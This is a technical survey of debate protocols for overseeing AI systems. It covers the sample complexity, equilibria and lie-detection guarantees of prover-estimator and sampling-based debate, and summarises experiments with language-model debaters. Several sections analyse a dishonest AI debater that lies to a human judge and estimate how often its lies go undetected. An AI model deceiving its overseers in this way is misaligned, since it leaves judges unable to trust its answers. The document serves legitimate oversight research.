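With one exception, stability and provability matter only for completeness. If they fail, an honest Proposer may go unrewarded, but a dishonest one gains nothing. The exception involves a method from Brown-Cohen and colleagues that makes an unstable argument stable by a vote over many independent pieces of evidence. Safety then depends on the evidence being independent, which the protocol does not check.

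Theorem 6.2 connects these payoffs to training. It assumes that training has reached an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium with the Proposer as leader, in which each player's choice is less than ε/ρ^(d+1) worse than the best available. By the corrected proof, the Proposer is then wrong on a fraction less than 5ε of questions. Provability and stability may fail on some questions, as long as the failures lower an honest Proposer's average payoff by no more than 2ε/ρ^(d+1). A failure on one question can lower its payoff on that question by about 1, so with ε = 0.01, ρ = 4 and d = 5, the theorem allows failures this large on only about five questions in a million.

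### A success test with a very small signal

Brown-Cohen and colleagues remark that a developer can tell whether training has succeeded from the Proposer's average payoff. Under the soundness bound, a Proposer that is wrong on a fraction γ of questions can average at most (1 − γ)/ρ^(d+1) + η against a good enough Responder, so an average above that limit shows that it is wrong on a smaller fraction. The developer doesn't need to know any of the right answers, so this test would be useful for questions that people can't check. It needs a well-trained Responder, because a dishonest Proposer can earn more against a weak one.

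It also needs a very precise measurement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not work out how precise, so the following calculation combines their payoff bounds with the sampling argument behind Hoeffding's inequality.

For ρ = 4 and d = 5, the honest payoff is guaranteed to be only 1/4⁶, or 1/4,096. A Proposer that is always wrong earns about zero against its best Responder. Single games can pay far more or far less than either average. If the Responder gives the last claim 50 percent and the Proposer guesses which way this is wrong, the human check pays plus or minus 0.5, about 2,000 times the honest average. To tell two averages apart, a developer needs a number of games proportional to

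variance of the payoff / (difference between the averages)²

If the variance is of order 1, this is ρ^(2(d+1)) = 4¹², or about 17 million judged games, ignoring constants. For payoffs between about −1.33 and 1.33, Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound of about 880 million games to estimate one average to within half the gap with 95 percent confidence.

Smaller differences take more games to detect. A Proposer that is wrong on a tenth of questions may earn only 1/40,960 less than an honest one, which raises the number of games from 17 million to 1.7 billion. The tolerance in Theorem 6.2 for ε = 0.01 is 1/409,600, and detecting a difference of that size takes on the order of 170 billion games.

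The estimate falls sharply if the payoff varies less:

| Payoff from game to game | Variance | Games, order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Swings of about 1 in most games | 1 | 17 million |
| About 1 in one game out of 4,096, otherwise 0 | 1/4,096 | 4,096 |
| Close to its average in every game | almost 0 | a few |

The last row can occur, since an honest Proposer earns exactly 1/4,096 each time it meets a Responder that gives every claim its true probability of 0 or 1. A Proposer that answers "about right" whenever it is unsure also avoids large swings in its payoff. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that training needs only O(ρ^d) debates before it gets a useful signal, which is about 1,000 here. This estimate matches the middle row up to a factor of ρ and is right if the signal consists of rare, large payoffs. Their theorems bound only averages, so they don't rule out the first row.

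### Objecting to a fragile argument

Li and colleagues build a simpler protocol on the same notion of stability. The Proposer now has to state which sub-claims are true, and the Responder gives no probabilities. In each round:

1. The Proposer splits the current claim into sub-claims and labels each one true or false. The labels must imply its answer to the current claim, or it loses.
2. The Responder checks how easily errors in the labels could overturn that answer. If the argument is too sensitive, the Proposer loses at once.
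3. Otherwise the Responder picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities computed from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues there.

After d rounds, the Proposer wins if its label for the last claim matches the human judgment.

The measure in step 2 is fractional block sensitivity. To compute it, the Responder gives each sub-claim a non-negative weight so that any set of errors that would overturn the answer has a total weight of at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. The corrected prover-estimator paper shows that a split is ρ-stable exactly when this number is at most ρ.

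Li and colleagues illustrate it with published papers and a majority vote. Suppose the Proposer says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of the 66 labels are wrong. The best weights are 1/17 for each of the 66 papers, which add up to 3.88. The Responder can pick one of the 66 at random, without knowing which labels are wrong, and find a wrong one with probability at least 17/66, or about a quarter.

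If the Proposer instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single wrong label overturns the majority. The fractional block sensitivity is 50, and the Responder might have to check all 50 papers to find the error. With a limit of ρ = 4, the Responder objects and wins. The smallest majority that passes is 66 of 99, so the limit excludes some true claims, such as a correct claim of a 50 to 49 majority. Li and colleagues consider this restriction natural for fuzzy human judgments, since an argument that depends on every judgment being right deserves suspicion.

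The sampling rule works for any way of combining sub-claims. If the Proposer's answer is wrong, its wrong labels form a set that overturns the answer, so their weights sum to at least 1, while all the weights together sum to at most ρ. Each round therefore keeps the debate on a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ, and a single pass through all d rounds catches the lie with probability at least ρ^(−d). Chen and colleagues' robustness condition for a single prover is a special case in which all the weights are equal.

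For ρ = 4 and d = 5, the chance of catching a lie is at least 1 in 1,024 per pass. With 99 papers at every level, the full tree would have 9.5 billion end points. An honest Proposer never loses a pass, so the Responder can repeat the debate and win if the Proposer loses even one pass. O(ρ^d log n) passes make the chance of missing a lie negligible for inputs of length n. In the example, 4,714 passes catch a lie with 99 percent probability. A training run of 10,000 such games would take up to 47 million judgments.

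This count assumes the judge never errs. If the judge is wrong about one final claim in a thousand, an honest Proposer survives all 4,714 passes less than 1 percent of the time. The rule would then have to compare failure rates, which takes more passes. The count also leaves out checking that each split is valid. Li and colleagues assume a simple rule for this that everyone agrees on in advance, but if a person had to approve every split, each pass would take up to five more judgments.

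### Why no protocol of this kind does much better

Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound. Suppose every split in a given tree has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ, and no two end points ask the judge the same question. Then any method that gets the main claim right with probability 1 − ε, whatever the judge's answers are, needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d queries. In the example, 99 percent reliability requires at least 1,004 queries, compared with 4,714 for the protocol. The bound holds even if the method has access to the whole tree and help from an honest Responder.

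The proof shows how a method with m queries can miss errors that overturn the main claim. The method has to spread its queries over the end points, and some set of such errors receives at most a 1/ρ^d share of them. If the judge's answers change only on that set, the method detects the change with probability at most m/ρ^d.

The bound counts the Responder's queries together with the judge's, so it is not a bound on human judgments alone. In doubly-efficient debate, one human judgment is enough because the debaters do the rest of the computation. Similarly, a Responder that predicted the judge well might find a lie by itself and show the judge only that claim. The bound also assumes that the judge is a black box. Li and colleagues consider this the main assumption to relax, although they think it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgment.

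### Which equilibrium is easier to train

In prover-estimator debate, the right probabilities for the Responder to give depend on what the Proposer can detect. Each time training changes the Proposer, the Responder's probabilities may become exploitable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend several updates to the Responder for every update to the Proposer. If each update uses a new batch of games, then with five Responder updates per Proposer update, only one game in six directly improves the Proposer.

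The sampling rule of Li and colleagues needs no such updates. When the rule for combining sub-claims is explicit, an ordinary computer program could do the sampling, and only the Proposer would have to learn. The Proposer's chance of winning with a given strategy would then stay the same throughout training, which is the best support for the claim that dominant strategies are easier to train.

For the Responder, however, the rule is close to dominant only after many passes. In a single pass, a Responder that knows where a particular Proposer tends to lie does better by going straight there. A stable target may also be slow to learn. A Proposer that lies may win 1,023 of 1,024 passes, so single passes do little to discourage lying. Li and colleagues argue for the advantage in training but report no experiment that measures it.

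Some evidence suggests that the Stackelberg version is hard to train. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small Llama models in prover-estimator debate on reading-comprehension questions, with larger language models as the judge. They updated the Responder in every iteration and the Proposer in every fifth. The Responder's accuracy stayed around 0.6 without a clear upward trend, and the Proposer barely changed from its starting point. In a sample debate, the sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the Responder gave almost everything a probability near 50 percent.

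Guan and Hou conclude that the protocol's incentives do not match what gradient-based training can learn, and that the failure is structural rather than a matter of scale. Their experiment is too small to establish this. The Proposer received only 20 updates in a run of 100 iterations, the largest model had 8 billion parameters, and the judge's verdicts were noisy. They also trained the Responder directly on the judge's labels for sub-claims. This uses more judgments per game than the protocol's single check, and it replaces the payoffs that the theorems apply to.

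## A debate small enough to list: learning from wins and losses

The theorems about prover-estimator debate assume that training has already reached an equilibrium. We know almost exactly how many games it takes to get there in one case, when each player picks its arguments from a short list and someone could write down every possible debate.

In this example, two players debate one yes-or-no question in three turns. The Proposer opens with one of ten arguments, five for yes and five for no, so its opening also commits it to an answer. The Responder picks one of ten replies, and the Proposer picks one of ten rejoinders, which makes 1,000 possible debates. The judge then names a winner. The judge is noisy, so each debate has a fixed probability of a Proposer win. The players know their options but not these probabilities, and they learn only from who won.

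### What a debater knows when it moves

An **information set** is a group of game positions that the player to move cannot tell apart. In the example, the Responder has ten information sets, one for each opening. The Proposer has 101, one at the start and one for each of the 100 combinations of opening and reply.

**Perfect recall** means that a player never forgets what it has seen and done, so it can reach each of its information sets through only one sequence of its own earlier information sets and moves.

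**Bandit feedback** means that a player learns the results of only the moves it made. The name comes from slot machines, also called one-armed bandits, where pulling one machine's lever reveals nothing about the others.

A debate in which the players take turns in public has perfect information, because every information set contains a single position. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes the exchange of arguments this way. Some versions of debate do hide something:

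- **Simultaneous answers.** If both debaters answer before seeing the other's answer, neither knows the full position. The 2019 paper treats this stage as a matrix game, a table with a row for each answer by one debater and a column for each answer by the other.
- **Private reasoning.** A debater that has run a calculation or read a document out of the opponent's sight knows something about the position that the opponent doesn't.
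- **Separately questioned copies.** If the copy of the Proposer that gives the final evidence in prover-estimator debate counts as the same player, that player has forgotten its own earlier moves.

The bounds below allow hidden information but require perfect recall. They therefore cover the first two cases and not the third.

### The number of games

Bai, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Near-Optimal Learning of Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information*, study two-player zero-sum games that unfold as a tree of moves. Let X and Y be the numbers of information sets of the two players, and A and B the numbers of moves available at each. The players reach an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium after about

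(XA + YB) / ε²

games, leaving out constants, logarithms and a factor that depends on the number of turns. Here ε limits the sum of what the two players could gain by switching strategies.

In the example, XA + YB is 101 × 10 + 10 × 10, or 1,110. With ε = 0.1 this gives 111,000 judged games. At five minutes per game, that is 9,250 hours of judging, or between four and five years of full-time work for one person.

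The learning rules limit regret after T games to about √(XA·T) for the Proposer and √(YB·T) for the Responder. The formula follows from these limits and the link between regret and equilibrium.

The zero-sum rule alone greatly reduces the 3.5 billion games needed to test 1,000 Proposers against 1,000 Responders pair by pair. If both sides use a standard bandit algorithm, the number of games grows with the *sum* of the two menu sizes, as Ito, Luo and colleagues (2025) recall in *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback*. This is because each player only has to learn how its options do against the opponents it actually meets. With ε = 0.1, the total is 2,000/0.01, or 200,000 games, before constants and logarithms.

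Using the structure of the game tree saves many more games. The Responder has 10¹⁰ complete plans, because each plan specifies a reply to each of ten openings. The Proposer has 10¹¹, because each of its plans specifies an opening and a rejoinder to each possible reply. An algorithm that treated every plan as a separate option would need about 11 trillion games. But with perfect recall, the probability of reaching any point in the game is a product of one factor from each player and one from chance, so one verdict gives information about every plan that contains the same moves.

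### Earlier bounds and the limit

*Model-Free Learning for Two-Player Zero-Sum Partially Observable Markov Games with Perfect Recall* (Kozuno, Munos and colleagues, 2021) presents IXOMD, an algorithm that does not need to be given the tree in advance but whose bound grows with the square of the number of information sets. Balanced OMD, the algorithm of Bai and colleagues, removes the square but has to be told which moves lead to which information sets. After an earlier version of Bai and colleagues' work appeared, *Adapting to game trees in zero-sum imperfect information games* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2022) introduced Balanced FTRL, which reduces the bound's dependence on the number of turns H, and Adaptive FTRL, which learns the shape of the tree during play.

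| Algorithm | Must know the tree | Bound | Example, ε = 0.1 and H = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IXOMD | No | H²(X²A + Y²B)/ε² | 92.7 million |
| Balanced OMD | Yes | H³(XA + YB)/ε² | 3.0 million |
| Adaptive FTRL | No | H²(XA + YB)/ε² | 1.0 million |
| Balanced FTRL | Yes | H(XA + YB)/ε² | 333,000 |

These figures still omit constants and logarithms. If all menus have the same size, a version of Balanced FTRL also avoids the factor H, which returns the figure in the last row to 111,000.

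No algorithm can do much better in the worst case, even if it controls both players. Bai and colleagues prove this with a game in which one long sequence of moves is slightly better than all the others, and verdicts on the other sequences give no hint of which one it is. The 2022 paper by Fiegel and colleagues extends the lower bound to guarantees that hold with a stated probability. It also adds a factor of H for games with menus of different sizes, but the proof uses a game that gives a reward at every step, unlike a debate that ends in one verdict.

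For a debate, the worst case would be a judge whose reaction to one argument doesn't help predict their reaction to a similar one. Human judges are more predictable, and a method has to use that predictability to beat the bound.

The constants matter a good deal. Fiegel and colleagues state theirs in their 2022 paper, so we can calculate the guarantee for the example. If we count only each player's own turns and require 95 percent confidence, Balanced FTRL is guaranteed to reach ε = 0.1 after about 88 million games, almost 800 times the simple estimate.

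### Judging every debate instead

A trainer who controls both players in a public debate can more simply have each of the 1,000 debates judged 2,120 times. As with the 1,000 candidate Proposers earlier, this gives every win probability to within 0.05, with 95 percent confidence. The trainer can then work backwards from the last turn to find the best moves. Each player's estimated payoff is off by at most 0.05, so the result is an equilibrium to within 0.1. This takes 2.12 million judged games, about a fortieth of what the self-play guarantee requires. If the judge always gave the same verdict on the same debate, 1,000 games would be enough to find an exact equilibrium.

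Spreading the verdicts evenly wastes some of them when some openings are clearly bad. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Best Arm Identification* (Kaufmann and Koolen, 2017) studies a tree with noisy win-or-loss results at its ends and looks only for the best first move. Finding that move would be enough here, since the opening contains the answer. The algorithm keeps a range of plausible win rates for every debate and uses these to compute a range for each opening. It then compares the leading opening with its strongest challenger and samples a debate that starts with whichever of the two is more uncertain.

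The main term of the bound sums 1/g² over all debates, where g is at least ε and at least the gap between the best and second-best openings. g is also larger if a move leading to the debate was a clear mistake. Suppose ε is 0.1. If the best opening leads by 0.4, each debate contributes no more than 6.25 to the sum. If it leads by 0.1 or less, a debate can contribute up to 100.

### How the count grows

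In a public debate with n turns and b possible arguments per turn, XA + YB equals b + b² + … + bⁿ. Most of this sum comes from the last term, bⁿ, which is the number of possible debates.

| Arguments per turn | Turns | Questions | XA + YB | Games at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 1 | 1,110 | 111,000 |
| 20 | 3 | 1 | 8,420 | 842,000 |
| 100 | 3 | 1 | 1,010,100 | 101 million |
| 10 | 5 | 1 | 111,110 | 11.1 million |
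| 10 | 7 | 1 | 11,111,110 | 1.1 billion |
| 10 | 3 | 100 | 111,000 | 11.1 million |

Adding two turns multiplies the count by as much as having a hundred questions does. The questions multiply the count because each has its own information sets and the algorithms carry nothing over from one question to another, so a debater trained on these hundred questions would have learned nothing about the next one. A debate in English has far too many possible statements to list, so its theory needs different assumptions.

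### Trying the neglected branches

The bounds hold only if the players keep trying every part of the tree that could matter, which plain self-play doesn't ensure. Suppose one of the Proposer's openings is the best, but only when followed by a particular rejoinder. In its first games with that opening, the Proposer tries other rejoinders and loses. If it learns by a rule that favours whatever has won so far, it then drops the opening and never finds the right rejoinder.

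Choosing moves at random doesn't solve the problem if some branches are larger than others, as Kozuno et al. and Fiegel et al. both point out. If nine openings allow only one reply each and the tenth allows 91, the Proposer can still face 100 different situations on its last turn. But if it opens at random and the Responder spreads its replies evenly, each of the 91 situations after the tenth opening comes up once in 910 games. A *balanced* policy picks each opening in proportion to the number of situations it can lead to, so the tenth opening gets 91 percent of the games and every situation comes up about once in 100.

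Balanced CFR, a second algorithm by Bai and colleagues, plays such exploratory games explicitly. Each round goes as follows:

1. The Proposer selects one of the turns to explore, and the Responder keeps its current strategy.
2. Before that turn, the Proposer picks each move in proportion to the number of information sets it can lead to at the selected turn. At the selected turn itself, it picks uniformly at random.
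3. From then on, it follows its current strategy until the judge names a winner.
4. The Proposer records the result for the move it explored, divided by the probability that the exploration would lead there. Rare situations therefore count for more.
5. The Proposer repeats this for every turn and then shifts its strategy towards the moves with better results. The Responder does the same while the Proposer holds still.

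A round takes 2H games, or six in the example. Many of them contain arguments that the debaters already consider weak, but the judge still has to decide them. Balanced OMD avoids the separate exploratory games and puts the same weights into its learning rule. It also slightly underestimates the losses from moves it has rarely tried, so it is more likely to try them again. Its guarantee requires a factor of H fewer games than Balanced CFR's.

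With the original menus, every opening allows ten replies, so balanced and uniform exploration are the same. A trainer who has only a log of past games cannot explore, so the log must already cover the strategies that matter.

The algorithms may differ less in practice than in theory. In 2022, Fiegel and colleagues tested four of them and a variant on three small games, including Leduc poker, where each player has 1,092 moves in total, close to the Proposer's 1,010 in the example. After tuning, all of them performed about equally well, but with the learning rates from the theory they did barely better than their worst-case bounds. The tuning required separate training runs for each game and each setting. This is easy when a computer scores the game, but with human judges every run would require more judgments.

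### The average strategy and the final one

Like all regret-based guarantees, the self-play bounds above cover only the *average* of the strategies that a player used during training. The formula that Kozuno and colleagues use to compute this average weights each past strategy at an information set by how likely the player's own moves under that strategy were to lead there. A past Proposer strategy that never used the third opening therefore does not affect the average after that opening. Drawing one past strategy at random before each game and playing it to the end gives the same result.

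Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) note in *The Harder Path* that there is no obvious way to compute this average for a neural network. Averaging the weights of two networks does not average their behaviour. A developer could store many snapshots and draw one for each question, but each answer would then come from a single snapshot, and the theorem guarantees nothing about any individual snapshot. A developer who deploys only the final model needs a guarantee about that model, which theorists call *last-iterate convergence*.

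Such guarantees can require many more games. The table shows how the number of games played grows with the required precision in matrix games, where each player makes a single move. It leaves out constants, logarithms and the size of the game.

| Guarantee | Error after t games | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average strategy | t^(−1/2) | 100 | 10,000 |
| Final strategy, opponent's moves hidden, on average over runs | t^(−1/3) | 1,000 | 1 million |
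| Final strategy, opponent's moves hidden, with high probability | t^(−1/4) | 10,000 | 100 million |
| Final strategy, opponent's moves visible | t^(−1/2) | 100 | 10,000 |

The first result of this kind, from 2023, guaranteed that the error shrinks as t^(−1/8). *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) improved this to t^(−1/5). *The Harder Path* then proved that t^(−1/4) is the best possible rate when the guarantee must hold with high probability and neither player sees the other's moves.

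The reason is that, in some games, an opponent at equilibrium mixes its moves so that all of the player's options win equally often, and the player then learns nothing from the results. If the opponent is a distance d from that mixture, each game gives the player information of order (dε)² about a difference of size ε in the rules, so detecting that difference takes about 1/(dε)² games. During ordinary training d can stay large, and the number of games needed is about 1/ε². If every strategy along the way has to be close to equilibrium, d must shrink to about ε, and the number rises to about 1/ε⁴.

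In debate training, the trainer runs both players and keeps the transcripts, so the opponent's moves are visible. Hait, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* that seeing these moves removes the penalty. Their algorithm also updates the strategies only about log t times in t games. If each batch of games between updates is twice as long as the one before, 111,000 games need only 17 updates, so many people could judge the games in a batch in parallel.

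Their result covers only matrix games, though, and the three-turn example written as a matrix has 10¹¹ rows. For trees, Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier*, proved a t^(−1/4) guarantee that does not require seeing the opponent's moves. They don't compute its constants, but they expect them to be large in theory and reasonable in practice. The error bound is proportional to the total number of moves, which is 1,110 in the example. Even with the unknown constant set to 1 and the logarithm left out, the bound falls below 0.1 only after about 2 × 10¹⁷ games.

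Easier games may need to be played far fewer times. Ito and colleagues show that if a matrix game has a unique equilibrium in which neither player randomises, a simple algorithm's final strategy after t plays converges to it with an error of order t^(−1/2), even when the moves are hidden. The number of plays needed to identify the equilibrium depends on how much worse the other moves do. With ten moves per player, if each alternative does 0.2 worse than the equilibrium move, the number is 450 times a constant. If each does only 0.02 worse, it is 45,000 times the same constant.

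This is promising for debate, because every public turn-taking game has an equilibrium without randomisation. But the result does not carry over directly, because two plans that differ only in their response to a reply the Responder never gives win equally often. The gap between them is then zero, which makes the bound infinite. Ito and colleagues leave games with several turns as an open problem.

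Other recent results measure regret against a less demanding standard. *Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) uses the payoff that the best single move guarantees, and *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) uses the equilibrium payoff. In both cases, regret grows much more slowly than √T. But a debater can meet either standard against a weak opponent without learning to withstand a strong one.

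### From a small payoff gap to honest answers

Even if training reaches an ε-approximate equilibrium, the Proposer may still lie often, as in the earlier example of a judge who favours honest answers by only 55 to 45. One of the two-by-two games from Ito and colleagues is a more extreme case. A player at equilibrium uses the second row 3 percent of the time, but would give up less than 0.01 by always using it.

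A steady win rate is even weaker evidence. *Instance-dependent Sample Complexity Bounds for Zero-sum Matrix Games* (Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff, 2023) proves that it can take fewer games to find strategies with the right average payoff than to find strategies that nobody can exploit. In matching pennies, a player who always shows heads wins as often as at equilibrium if the opponent flips a fair coin, but would lose every time to an opponent who noticed the pattern.

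If the judge punishes lies by a definite margin, the share of wrong answers has an explicit limit. Let v be the Proposer's win probability when it opens with the best argument for the right answer and both sides play optimally from there. Suppose every opening for the wrong answer has a value of at most v − m. In a public debate the Responder sees the opening, so a single strategy can hold every opening to its value. Against that Responder, a Proposer that gives the wrong answer in a fraction γ of games wins at most v − γm. At an ε-approximate equilibrium it must win at least v − ε. It follows that

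γ ≤ ε / m

For doubly-efficient debate with noisy judges, the 60 and 40 percent guarantees of Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a margin of at least 0.2 if the Proposer chooses which claim to defend. With ε = 0.1, the formula then shows only that at most half of the answers are wrong. Limiting errors to 5 percent requires ε = 0.01, which raises the simple estimate for the three-turn example from 111,000 games to 11.1 million. With the 55-to-45 judge, the same limit requires 44.4 million games.

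The 2019 paper on truth-telling treats the sign of the margin as a property of the debate's design that training can't change. If the right answer has no advantage on a tenth of the questions, the upper bound on the error rate becomes 0.1 + ε/m, and more games reduce only the second term.

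## Debate in natural language: learning with a best-response oracle

A vocabulary of 1,024 words allows 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, different hundred-word arguments. Hazan (2023), in *AI Safety by Debate via Regret Minimization*, gives 2¹⁰⁰⁰ as a rough and perhaps low estimate of the number of strategies in a debate, and says that none of the algorithms in his textbook can handle a game of that size.

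*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, including Hazan, 2023; not the group that wrote *How to Avoid Debate*) looks for algorithms that can. The paper assumes that a capable language model can find a good reply without anyone listing the alternatives. It represents such a model mathematically as a best-response oracle, a subroutine that takes the opponent's past play and returns the best reply to it.

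### Two kinds of regret

The model is a matrix game in which both debaters choose one of N utterances at the same time and earn rewards between 0 and 1. They play T rounds with the same matrix, which amounts to debating one question T times.

*External regret*, the usual kind, compares a debater's total reward with what it would have received by always using the best single utterance. *Internal regret* compares that total with what the debater would have received had it replaced one utterance with another every time it used it, such as citing the precedent whenever it had cited the statute.

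Suppose a debater cites a statute in 600 rounds and wins 300 of them, then cites a precedent in 400 rounds and wins 240. The debater has no external regret, because it won 540 of the 1,000 rounds and no single utterance would have won more than 520. But its internal regret is 60, because citing an expert's testimony instead of the statute would have won 360 of those 600 rounds rather than 300.

If both debaters have low external regret, the record of their joint play approaches a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a probability distribution over pairs of utterances where neither debater gains by committing to a fixed utterance before learning which one was drawn for it. If both have low internal regret, the record approaches a *correlated equilibrium*, where neither debater gains by switching even after learning which utterance was drawn for it.

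Ordinary debate is zero-sum, so low external regret is enough for a Nash equilibrium, as Chen and colleagues point out themselves.

### Why an exact oracle is not enough

In *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, Hazan and Koren (2015) count the steps a player needs when each oracle call or payoff lookup takes one step. Without an oracle, the number grows in proportion to N. An exact best-response oracle reduces it to about √N, and they prove that no algorithm does better in general. In their hardest games, each best response is only a small improvement on the last, so the player needs a very long sequence of them.

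Chen and colleagues restate this as a claim that efficient algorithms cannot avoid regret of order √N. The original theorem is about running time, not the number of rounds. With unlimited computation, a standard method called multiplicative weights needs only about log N / ε² rounds, but it updates N separate weights in each round.

A player that always uses the exact best response to past play is also predictable. Suppose a debater has two arguments and always uses the one with the better record. An opponent who keeps the same records can prepare for that argument every time and win every round, even though the debater would have won about half of them by sticking to either argument.

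### Follow-the-perturbed-leader

Random noise solves both problems. Kalai and Vempala's algorithm from 2005, follow-the-perturbed-leader, works as follows:

1. Draw a random bonus for each of the N utterances.
2. Add each utterance's bonus to the total reward it would have earned against the opponent's past play.
3. Use the utterance with the highest sum.
4. Record what the opponent said and repeat, with new bonuses if the opponent may adapt.

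Chen and colleagues assume an oracle that carries out the first three steps in a single call. They call it a smooth optimization oracle, which is the same thing as a "perturbed oracle".

The proof compares the debater with one that sees each round's payoffs before choosing. That debater's only regret would come from the bonuses. The real debater does worse only if seeing the round's payoffs would have changed its choice, and large random bonuses make that unlikely. But bonuses that are too large lead it to choose weak utterances. The best bonus size gives a regret of about √(T ln N).

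Dividing by T and setting the result equal to ε gives

T = ln N / ε²

For N = 2¹⁰⁰⁰, ln N is about 693, so reaching ε = 0.1 takes roughly 70,000 rounds. The table leaves out constants and, in the first two rows, logarithms.

| Help available | Steps for average regret ε | N = 2¹⁰⁰⁰, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff lookups only | N / ε² | 10³⁰³ |
| Exact best-response oracle | √N / ε² | 3 × 10¹⁵² |
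| Perturbed oracle | ln N / ε² | 70,000 |

The constants are moderate. Chen and colleagues' proof for their main algorithm has a factor of about 6 in the regret, which raises the number of rounds from 70,000 to 2.5 million. Keeping the *sum* of both debaters' regrets at 0.1 takes four times as many rounds, or about 10 million.

Doubling the length of the utterances only doubles the number of rounds, provided the debaters each speak once and at the same time. If the Responder hears the Proposer first, its plan must include a reply to each of the N possible utterances, so it has N^N complete plans. The logarithm of that number is N ln N, so the bound becomes exponential in the length again.

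One way around this is to count only the strategies a particular neural network can represent. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has at most 2 to the power of 16 billion settings, so the formula gives about 1.1 trillion rounds for ε = 0.1. This figure would at least cover debates with several turns and many questions.

### The fixed-point step

The main algorithm in Chen and colleagues' paper minimises internal regret as well. Its options are the N² possible replacement rules of the form "instead of i, say j". Each round goes as follows:

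1. Draw random bonuses for the rules, and ask a perturbed oracle which rule would have improved past play the most. Do this S times with new bonuses.
2. Average the S answers into one mixed rule.
3. Find a strategy that the mixed rule leaves unchanged, and play it.

The strategy in the last step is a fixed point, meaning that the mixed rule leaves it unchanged. Suppose the mixed rule gives weight 0.75 to replacing the statute with the precedent and 0.25 to the reverse. A debater who cites the statute a quarter of the time is at the fixed point, because the two replacements cancel out. The debater therefore earns exactly what the mixed rule would earn. Follow-the-perturbed-leader ensures that the mixed rule does almost as well as the best single rule, so no single replacement could have helped the debater much.

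S rules involve at most 2S utterances, so the fixed point can be computed over those alone. Computing it over all N utterances would normally be infeasible. Avoiding this was the technical advance, since earlier methods for internal regret needed time proportional to N or N².

The theorem sets S = T log(T/δ), where δ is the allowed probability of failure. For 70,000 rounds and δ = 0.05, that is almost a million oracle calls per round and about 68 billion in total for each debater. Follow-the-perturbed-leader needs one call per round. The algorithm that makes more calls is useful in games that are not zero-sum, for example if a trainer also penalised both debaters for long transcripts.

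### What an oracle call costs

The 70,000 rounds do not include the oracle's work. Each call searches N utterances for the one that would have done best against everything the opponent has said. The model treats each call as one unit of time and does not count any judgments the search uses.

Suppose a trainer builds an oracle by sampling 1,000 candidate utterances and testing each against the opponent's past play. At the precision used earlier for 1,000 candidate Proposers, one call takes 2.12 million judged games. Two debaters make 140,000 calls in 70,000 rounds, so training takes about 297 billion judged games. Reusing old verdicts would avoid many of these games if the same candidates kept coming back, but a game where they always did would be small enough to list, and the trainer wouldn't need an oracle.

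Another difficulty is that the original algorithm needs a separate random bonus for every action, and an ordinary best-response oracle cannot take these bonuses into account. In *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning and Auction Design*, Dudík, Haghtalab and colleagues (2016) explain this problem and replace the bonuses with invented opponent moves. The player adds these moves to the real record and asks an ordinary oracle for the best response to the combined record.

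This works if there is a short list of M opponent moves such that any two of the player's actions earn different rewards against at least one move on the list. Nobody has shown that debate has such a list. If one exists, it needs at least 1,000 replies to distinguish 2¹⁰⁰⁰ utterances, because M replies with win-or-loss verdicts can distinguish at most 2^M. Dudík and colleagues' regret bound grows as M√T over T rounds, so M = 1,000 and ε = 0.1 give 100 million rounds, before constants.

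The oracle must also be very accurate. In the same theorem, an oracle error of ε adds ε to the regret in every round, where ε is measured on the *total* reward over all past rounds. At round 70,000, an error of 0.1 therefore means the oracle's choice can be worse than the best by only about 0.0000014 per past round.

Real training falls well short of this. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter Llama model learned through reinforcement learning to persuade a fixed 8-billion-parameter model. It became much more persuasive, including to two models it had not trained against. Frontier models still did better, so training had not found the best response to the fixed listener.

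Training a model to answer a single oracle call also takes a lot of compute. *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs* (2025) replaces training with prompting. A language model analyses the opponent's strategy for weaknesses and proposes several new strategies, and the algorithm keeps the one that scores highest. This takes much less compute, but it finds only the best of the proposed strategies.

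### The 2023 experiments

Chen and colleagues tested whether noise helps in actual debates between language models. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for both debaters and the judge, in December 2023 and January 2024. The 100 questions came from the easier part of QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. One debater defended the correct answer and the other defended the most tempting wrong one. Only the debaters could read the passage. Each debate lasted up to five rounds. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer, and both debaters saw these probabilities as their rewards.

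There were four conditions:

- **Control.** The debaters always chose the most likely next word.
- **Reward noise.** Each debater saw the judge's probabilities with separate random errors, which had a standard deviation of 0.2.
- **Sampling.** The debaters chose their words partly at random, at a temperature of 0.8.
- **Combined.** The debaters had both kinds of noise.

The judge picked the correct answer more often in all three noisy conditions than in the control, but only the combined condition reached statistical significance (p = 0.045 in a one-tailed test). The combined condition also reduced the number of debates without a decision (p = 0.035). This evidence is too weak to support Chen and colleagues' claim that noise has a clear benefit. With three noisy conditions, a standard correction for multiple comparisons would require p below about 0.017, and neither result meets that threshold.

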